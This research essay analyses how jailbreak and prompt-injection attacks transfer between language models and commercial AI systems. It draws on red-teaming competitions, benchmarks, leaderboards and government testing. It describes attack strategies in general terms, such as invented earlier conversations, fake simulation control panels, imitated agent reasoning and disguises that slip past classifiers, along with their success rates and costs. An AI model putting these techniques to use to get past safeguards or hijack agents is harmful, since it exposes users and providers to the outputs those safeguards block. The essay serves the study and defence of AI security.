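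People usually stop improving an attack once it succeeds, which could make upward transfer even rarer. If participants had produced the 80 attacks on the weak model this way, most would be barely strong enough to beat it, and the 6% and 38% in the bottom row would fall towards zero. The same people might have beaten the robust model if they had kept going. Low transfer from Qwen3 VL to Opus 4.5 therefore does not show that ideas that work on Qwen3 VL are useless starting points for attacking Opus.

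### An asymmetry that follows from counting

In another experiment, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested six web agents on the same 630 prepared injections, placed in copies of popular websites (*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*). An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. GPT-5 clicked in 80 cases, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 128 and DeepSeek-R1 in 273.

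Of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5, 71 (88.8%) also worked on DeepSeek-R1. Those 71 made up only 26.0% of the 273 attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Whenever two models face the same attacks, the transfer rate must be lower from the model on which more attacks succeed to the model on which fewer do. We therefore can't infer from the asymmetry alone why the attacks work.

The size of the overlap is more informative. The table compares it with the overlap expected if success on one model were unrelated to success on the other, and with the maximum possible overlap, which would occur if attacks could be strictly ranked by strength.

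| Pair of models | Expected if unrelated | Attacks that worked on both | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 16 | 72 | 80 |
| GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 | 35 | 71 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 | 55 | 107 | 128 |

In all three pairs, the overlap is much closer to the maximum than to the number expected by chance, so a single scale of attack strength describes these results fairly well. Korgul and colleagues call the attacks that beat the strongest model an "approximate subset" of those that beat weaker ones. However, some of the overlap comes from the setting rather than the wording. Of the 80 successful attacks on GPT-5, 77 used a button, and buttons worked better than links on every model.

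Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is a useful check on the idea that overcoming safety training makes an attack transferable. It clicked in only 17% of cases, the second-lowest rate, but it also completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks, so its resistance may have been due as much to incompetence as to training. The attacks that worked on it still transferred to the other five models at rates of 57% to 78%, about as well as the attacks on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Attacks can apparently transfer well from any model on which few attacks succeed, even if safety training isn't the reason they fail.

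In the competition, unlike in this experiment, participants wrote separate attacks for each model. The two transfer rates for a pair of models can therefore be based on different successes, so counting alone does not guarantee the asymmetry. Selection of the strongest attacks would still tend to produce it.

### Results that one scale does not explain

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes the idea of a single scale more realistic by allowing for chance. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, apply it to language models by treating each model as a test-taker and each prompt as a test question. Written for attacks, their formula becomes

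P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − r)))

where s is the strength of the attack, r is the robustness of the model, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as s passes r. Under this formula, every attack is more likely to work on a less robust model than on a more robust one. The order of the models must be the same for every set of attacks, and an attack found on a robust model should work at least as often on weaker models as when someone repeats it on the original.

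The models ranked differently in the competition and the replay. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the most vulnerable model when people attacked it directly, but in the replay attacks succeeded less often on Gemini (45%) than on Qwen3 VL (53%) or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). More of the replayed attacks had originally targeted Gemini than any other model, which should have raised its rate. But participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, so uneven effort may explain part of the change.

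Models also had different weak points, which a single success rate for each model cannot show. Across the whole competition, attacks succeeded most often against tool-using agents (4.82%), followed by agents that operated a graphical interface (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, succeeded more often when it operated a graphical interface (16.2%) than when it used tools (8.9%). The same was true of Opus 4.5, at much lower rates (1.1% and 0.6%).

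Some attacks also failed on models that should have been vulnerable to them. Gray Swan published 95 attacks, about a third of the 276 it had replayed, that had beaten Qwen3 VL but worked on none of the closed models. One of those closed models, Nova 1 Premier, was almost as vulnerable as Qwen3 VL overall, so nearly all of these attacks should have worked on it if the models formed a strict scale of vulnerability. Some of the failures were probably due to chance, because each attack was tried only once on each model.

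The lowest transfer rate for the attacks on Opus 4.5, 44%, supports the same conclusion. That rate is impossible with 44 attacks, since 19 successes would be 43% and 20 would be 45%. It probably belongs to one of the models without image input, which received fewer attacks. Those were all open-weight models that did worse overall than the Claude and GPT models, so a single scale would predict one of the highest rates for them. With so few attacks, though, the difference could be due to chance.

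Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found more general evidence against a single scale of safety. They analysed the scores of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks covering refusal of harmful requests, unnecessary refusals and truthfulness. One factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data poorly, while three factors explained 77%. The benchmarks did not include prompt injection, and some of the refusal benchmarks agreed closely. A single scale may therefore describe resistance to one narrow kind of attack, even if it does not describe safety as a whole.

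### Evidence for a difference in kind

If attacks on robust models exploited a different weakness, they might also use different strategies. Dziemian and colleagues had language models sort the attempts into 27 strategies, such as claiming urgency or imitating the agent's reasoning. The success rates for 24 of these lay between 3.0% and 4.3%, so an attack's strategy was a poor predictor of its success. Imitating the agent's reasoning was among the best strategies against the GPT, Claude and open-weight models. The GPT and Claude models were also relatively susceptible to text that imitates formatting markers, while the open-weight models were relatively susceptible to other strategies. This suggests some differences between model families, but not a clear division between simple tricks for weak models and deeper attacks for robust ones.

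One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from a single participant, worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. Each attack presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that models share a weakness in how they learn to follow instructions. The result is good evidence of a shared weakness, but a very strong attack would also work on many models if they differed only in overall robustness.

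A fairer test would compare attacks of equal strength. Researchers could replay attacks many times on a third model and match attacks from robust source models with attacks from weak ones that succeed there equally often. If only strength matters, the two groups should transfer equally well to other models. If attacks from robust models exploit something more basic, they should still transfer better.

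### How far to trust the matrix

The most striking row of the matrix is based on 44 attacks. With about 40 attacks per target, a measured rate of 44% is compatible with true rates from about 30% to 59%. The uncertainty is larger than this range suggests because the attacks are not independent. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and several of the 44 attacks may be variations on one idea.

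Those 44 attacks also came from the few scenarios in which anyone beat Opus 4.5, whereas the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro covered every scenario. If those few scenarios were easier for attackers, attacks from them would work well on all models. Comparing source models within each scenario would remove this advantage, but each comparison would include few attacks on Opus.

The website hid the models' names, but participants could switch between models and reuse attacks that had worked. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated transfer. If someone beat a weak model and then beat Opus with the same text, the replay would count the text as an attack on Opus that transferred to the weak model. The team removed duplicates only within the same model and scenario, so one text could appear under several sources.

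Many attacks failed when the team repeated them on the model they had originally beaten. The rerun success rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models. The 44% to 81% transfer rate from Opus is very high by comparison, since attacks that beat Opus worked about as often on other models as they did when repeated on Opus. Because successful attacks often fail when repeated, a single failed replay is weak evidence that an attack cannot work on a model.

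Reasoning was switched off for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the replay, attacks succeeded on 30% of tries against Kimi K2 Thinking and 35% against the version without reasoning. That small difference suggests reasoning may help models resist attacks, but one pair of models is not enough to tell whether it would change the matrix. Reasoning could matter especially for attacks that insert false reasoning.

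An attack's success also depends on the software around the model. *INFUSE* (2026) took injections that had worked on coding agents in a simple program with only a command line and replayed them on the same models in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 attacks (22%) still worked. The models that had been most vulnerable in the first program did not always have the highest transfer rates. The competition kept the scenario the same when the model changed, so its transfer rates may be higher than an attacker would get when moving an attack to another company's product.

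Newer models resist the replayed attacks better. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic has since called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external indirect prompt injection benchmark. Results on old attacks can overstate robustness, because developers received the competition's attacks on their own models and could train against them. A model may resist all of those and still be vulnerable to new ones.

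### The matrix of an earlier competition

Gray Swan had run a larger competition in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 of the attacks succeeded. Participants could address the agent directly as its user or hide instructions in other material. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%. Some scenarios asked for forbidden content, such as malicious code, so the attacks were closer to ordinary jailbreaks than those in the later competition.

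The organisers selected 4,700 attacks, up to five per model and scenario, and measured how well they transferred between models. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports transfer rates of 15% to 50%, depending on the model. As in the later competition, attacks on robust models transferred better, and weak models were vulnerable to attacks on almost any other model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* proposes measuring an attack's strength by its transferability, which fits the idea of a single scale better than the later explanation in terms of deeper weaknesses.

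But the earlier results also depended on which company made the model. Attacks transferred particularly well between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. If robustness were a single scale, two equally robust models would be equally vulnerable to any attack, whoever made them. The highest success rates also generally came from replaying attacks on their original models, whereas a single scale would mean higher rates on weaker ones. Both findings suggest that attacks are partly fitted to a model or its family.

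Both competitions showed the same main asymmetry, but they are not fully independent. The same company ran both on the same platform with a similar method, and participants could use what they had learned from the first in the second.

### Robust image classifiers as sources of attacks

Experiments on image classifiers avoid the problem of selecting only successful attacks. An attacker slightly changes a picture's pixels so that the classifier mislabels it. Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust by training it on such pictures. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used the same method to alter 2,000 pictures to fool classifiers with and without this training, then tested the altered pictures on other classifiers.

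Pictures altered to fool robustly trained classifiers lowered average accuracy to 13.2% on other robustly trained classifiers and 26.6% on ordinary ones. With pictures altered to fool ordinary classifiers, accuracy was 48.1% on robustly trained classifiers and 32.9% on ordinary ones. The team counted every altered picture, whether or not it had fooled its source, so selecting rare successes cannot explain the difference. This somewhat supports the idea that attacking a robust model produces a different and more widely effective kind of attack.

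However, the changes to the pictures were fairly large. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that changes this large can lower accuracy simply by damaging the picture. They therefore used changes a quarter as large and counted only pictures that every classifier had originally labelled correctly. Attacks still transferred between robustly trained classifiers.

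Among language models, a robust source does not guarantee an attack that transfers, since Meade and colleagues' suffixes from Llama 2-7B failed on Vicuna-7B.

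## From open-weight models to the protected commercial models of 2026

Participants in the competition chose which models to attack and how long to keep trying, so the source models differed in the effort spent on them as well as in their robustness. An automated search can treat every source model the same way. Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, ran the same search on four open models and replayed the attacks found on each model against the other three. They then tried the best attacks from one of the four on five closed models. Their attack gives the model an invented earlier conversation to stay consistent with, which strengthens its tendency to continue the conversation relative to its tendency to refuse.

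The search had up to 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B judged the replies on a scale from 0 (no help) to 5 (a detailed guide that a novice could follow). A reply counted as a success if it scored at least 4 (nearly complete instructions).

### Four open models in order of resistance

The second column of the table gives the percentage of requests on which each model was jailbroken within ten attempts, which ranks the four models by resistance. The other columns give the percentage of attacks found on the row's model that succeeded on the column's model.

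| Source model | Yielded within ten attempts | On gpt-oss-120B | On gpt-oss-20B | On Llama 3.1-70B | On Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 40 | – | 72 | 46 | 70 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76 | 24 | – | 70 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 96 | 6 | 8 | – | 92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 2 | 16 | 64 | – |

Rates below the diagonal are upward transfers, and rates above it are downward ones. Llama and Qwen differ by only two requests out of 50, too few to say which is more robust, so the averages below leave out their transfers to each other:

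upward: (24 + 6 + 8 + 2 + 16) / 5 = 11.2%

downward: (72 + 46 + 70 + 70 + 82) / 5 = 68%

With the Llama–Qwen pair included, the averages are 20% and 72%. Leaving out the pair of gpt-oss models gives 8% and 67%, so the asymmetry does not depend on those two models being from the same family either.

Size alone does not explain this order. Llama has more than three times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20B, yet attacks found on gpt-oss-20B succeeded on Llama 70% of the time, while attacks found on Llama succeeded on gpt-oss-20B only 8% of the time. If upward transfer were defined by size, the averages over all six pairs would be 30% and 62%, a much smaller gap.

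The order of the models depends on the threshold. If only a score of 5 counts as success, attacks succeeded within ten attempts on 36% of requests for Llama and 48% for gpt-oss-20B. This reverses the two models and happens to restore the order by size. The first order is the more natural comparison for the transfer rates because both use a threshold of 4. It also agrees with the average success of the five attack methods that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues tried on each model.

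Most of the table fits the single-scale explanation, in which attacks differ only in strength and models only in robustness. The exception is the row for attacks from gpt-oss-120B, which worked on 72% of tries against gpt-oss-20B but only 46% against Llama, even though Llama was easier to break directly. The gpt-oss models come from the same developer and probably share much of their training, so some of these attacks may be specific to that family.

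As in the competition, stopping at the first success may have widened the gap between the two directions. The search stopped working on a request once an attack reached the top score. This happened within ten attempts for 62% of requests on Qwen, compared with 28% on gpt-oss-120B, so attacks on Qwen went through fewer rounds of improvement.

The conversational format seems to matter. When Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues put the same text into a single user message, average success on the four models fell from 97.5% to 73.5%, and the share of replies with the top score fell from 90% to 29%. Deng and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they moved one phrase across the marker that ends the user's message. But the search had selected these attacks because they worked as conversations, so almost any change of format would probably have weakened them.

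### Forty attacks on closed models

For the closed models, the team took 40 attacks that had earned the top score on gpt-oss-120B and sent them unchanged through the providers' public interfaces.

| Target | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 5 | Scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 (90%) | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 28 (70%) | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 (70%) | 9 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 (17.5%) | 3 | 26 |
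| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 (15%) | 2 | 25 |

The sample is small, but the main contrast is too large to be chance. With 40 attacks, a measured rate of 70% is compatible with true rates from about 55% to 82%, and 17.5% with rates from about 9% to 32%. The two Claude models differ by a single attack. The search had reached the top score on only 36 of the 50 requests, so some of the 40 attacks probably share a request, which makes the sample less varied.

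These are the strongest attacks from the most robust of the four open models, so a typical attack would do worse. All 40 had received the top score of 5 on gpt-oss-120B, some presumably partly by luck, but no more than 11 received it on any closed model.

The choice of judge is a more serious problem. The same model, gpt-oss-120B, was the source of the attacks, the judge that guided the search and the judge of the final replies. If it overrates a certain kind of answer, the search will favour attacks that produce such answers, and the judge will overrate them again when another model writes them. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased and leave checks by human raters and other judges to future work. A biased judge could have inflated the 70% for GPT-5, but it is unlikely to explain why more than half of the attacks on each Claude model got no help.

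It is also unclear whether any of these transfers went from a less robust model to a more robust one. The team did not run its search on the closed models, so there is no direct measure of their robustness to this attack. GPT-5 may be less resistant to it than gpt-oss-120B. OpenAI made both models, which might have helped the attacks transfer, but the attacks worked equally often on Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

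Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute Claude's low rates to Anthropic's alignment training. But they also assume that a provider may run filters and hidden instructions unknown to the attacker, which could also explain the low rates. A score of 0 may mean that the model refused or that a filter stopped the exchange.

### One set of attacks on four flagship systems

In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, tested whole commercial systems, including their filters. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 fixed attacks. A program drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced attacker put together the other 500. The attacks did not adapt to their targets, so the test measures how well publicly known methods carry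 over to systems whose developers could have prepared for them.

The 360 harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on half of 24 others. Attacks that passed both stages were tested on all 72 requests, and those that succeeded on at least 54 (75%) counted as universal jailbreaks for that model and domain.

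| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The systems differed little when harmful requests were sent without an attack. Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 requests ten times in this way. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. The weaker systems could also identify the requests as harmful. When asked to classify them, Grok 4.5 either labelled the request harmful or blocked it in all but one case, and the other three systems did so for all 360.

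### What the dollar figures measure

For Grok and Gemini, the average cost is simply the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

In this estimate, the attacker tests each combination on 8 requests and confirms the promising ones on 103. The estimate is higher when the successful combinations are close variants, because an attacker is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same idea than one of ten different ideas. The estimate for Grok is $102 in chemistry and $206 in cyber. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives only $24 for Grok in cyber, which appears to be the simple average.

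The figure of over $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If 0.3% of all combinations were universal jailbreaks for a system, 1,000 random draws would have only about a 5% chance of missing them all. Finding none therefore makes it likely that the true share is lower, and the bound is based on how many combinations an attacker would then have to try. The more than hundredfold spread (about 245 times, or $14,200 divided by $58) thus compares a measured cost with a minimum. The comparison also assumes that the attacker uses FAR.AI's tools and searches at random. Someone with a better method might break Claude Fable 5 for less, or might never succeed.

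The automated judging makes the counts conservative. Timm and colleagues compared it with human labels on 600 replies and found that it counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. If the misses were spread evenly across requests, an attack would have to work on about 98% of them to reach the 75% bar. In biology the judging missed a third of real successes, so even an attack that always worked would be expected to score only 67%. This may partly explain why the test found no universal biology jailbreak on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it cannot be the whole reason, because ten of the expert attacks passed the bar in biology on the older Grok 4.3. The misses were probably concentrated among borderline answers.

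Conditions differed slightly in the first round, when Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning setting and the other systems at a high one. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the two systems that resisted the attacks should have been easier to jailbreak at the lower setting.

Other tests support the top and bottom of the ranking but also show how quickly it can change. The security company F5 ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its August leaderboard (*Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not*, 2026). In F5's later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 is third, behind Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

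The form of attack can also change how models rank. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message and multi-message attacks on 15 closed models. With multi-message attacks, the success rate rose from 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.4, but fell by 35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of multi-message attacks by 45 points.

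### A good filter or a better-aligned model

On a commercial system, an attack usually has to get past both the model and the classifiers around it, which may check the model's reasoning as well as its input and output:

P(success) = P(the model complies) × P(the classifiers miss it, given that the model complies)

In an invented example, two systems look equally safe against a set of transferred attacks, for opposite reasons.

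| | Robust model without a classifier | Weak model with a good classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model complies | 2% | 40% |
| Classifier misses the exchange | – | 5% |
| Attack succeeds | 2% | 2% |
| Attack succeeds if a disguise makes the classifier miss half | 2% | 20% |

A failed transfer to the second system is poor evidence of how deeply its model is aligned. An attacker who disables the classifier, or disguises a request so that the classifier does not detect it, faces only a weakly aligned model.

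FAR.AI's results give some evidence of which kind of system it tested. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each provider blocked a plain request before the model began to answer. The table shows the average block rate across their two sets of requests, along with the estimated cost of a first universal jailbreak for the two systems that were jailbroken.

| Domain | Blocked: Claude Fable 5 | Blocked: GPT-5.6 Sol | Blocked: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Blocked: Grok 4.5 | Cost: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cost: Grok 4.5 |
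|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% | $307 | $102 |
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% | $393 | $136 |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% | $316 | $164 |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% | $581 | $206 |

Anthropic's filters blocked every plain request to Claude Fable 5, so those requests never tested the model's own refusals. Attacks may have passed the filters more often, since many disguise the request, but Timm and colleagues do not report how often attacks were blocked. Gemini and Grok resisted the attacks only in biology, the one domain where their providers blocked most plain requests. A model with generally deeper alignment would be expected to resist in neighbouring domains too. This pattern suggests that the filters, rather than the models' alignment, stopped the attacks,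 although the caveat about the judging in biology applies.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, OpenAI blocked hardly any plain chemical requests before the model answered, yet none of the 1,500 attacks was universal in chemistry. Something later in the process must have stopped them, perhaps the model's own refusals or a check on its reasoning or output.

Testing a model with the classifiers switched off gives a much clearer answer, but usually only the provider can do it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test, run without production safeguards, that replayed a fixed set of prompts automated attackers had written to jailbreak OpenAI's earlier models. The test measures transfer from those older models to a newer one. GPT-6 Astra, the better-trained model, refused at high rates, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often.

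OpenAI had trained Astra against automated attackers, so Astra might only have learned to recognise their style. To check this, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker not used in training. It also used attackers that adapt over several messages and were not used in training, and reports that Astra did better than earlier models against those too. This is better evidence of general robustness than resistance to familiar prompts, but it comes from the company that built the model.

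OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, and presents the gain as an improvement in the model, not the classifiers. Although Sol failed to refuse about two in five of these requests, FAR.AI found no universal cyber jailbreak for the complete system. The two sets of attacks differ, and OpenAI's prompts put Sol at a disadvantage because they targeted models of its generation or older. Still, together with the 88% of plain cyber requests that OpenAI blocked in advance, the comparison suggests that classifiers provided much of the complete system's protection.

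A change to the filter alone can also stop an attack. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* recounts that the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The model returned on 1 July, and FAR.AI tested it about two weeks later. A researcher who replayed the jailbreak before and after the fix would have seen transfer fall sharply, even if the underlying model had not changed.

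No comparable test without classifiers is available for the Claude models that resisted 70% or more of the 40 replayed attacks. A breakdown of the failures by topic would help separate the effect of training from that of classifiers. About half of the original 50 requests concerned chemical, biological or cyber threats, for which providers build dedicated classifiers, and the rest concerned misinformation, harassment and other illegal activities. If Claude resisted equally well on the second group, training would be the more likely cause. The indirect injection competition provides some evidence for training, since Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model there although the organisers had asked for filters to be turned off. However, the competition tested the hijacking of agents rather than jailbreaks.

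### Universal jailbreaks in expert hands

Experts who can adapt their attacks have done much better than any fixed set of attacks. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute defines these as attacks that work across a range of malicious requests and get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

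The effort required for a jailbreak has increased. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that transferred to one leading system and worked on biological misuse requests. Jailbreaking another system, released six months later, for the same kind of request took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

The second system may be strong against only some kinds of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works on these tests at the institute, gave the times for a single model as about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. If refusal training had deeply changed the model's behaviour in general, the gap would probably not be so large. The institute notes that some safeguards, such as additional monitoring models, may cover only one category of request. It also found large differences between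 providers, and Davies gave times of roughly 30 minutes and five hours for recent models from different companies.

More capable models were not much harder to attack. Using data from Gray Swan's earlier agent competition, the institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the progress to the effort companies put into building and testing defences. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can process a language or an encoding that a weaker monitoring model cannot. This mismatch between a model and its filter is the same kind that Wei and colleagues had described between pretraining and safety training.

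Open-weight models gain little from these defences, because anyone who runs one can switch off its monitoring and cheaply remove its trained refusals. The developer also cannot repair copies already downloaded. Moving from an open model to a protected commercial one therefore changes the surrounding system as well as the model's alignment.

Tests of GPT-5.5 show how much a fixed set of attacks can miss compared with adaptive testing. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for the model among their 1,500 attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts from the UK institute had found one earlier in 2026, which elicited prohibited cyber content on every malicious query that OpenAI supplied. The results do not strictly conflict, because OpenAI may have strengthened the system between the two tests.

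Such attacks no longer depend entirely on human experts. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI left this technique and other adaptive searches out of its first test because of their cost. However, Timm and colleagues say these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, where fixed attacks tend to stall.
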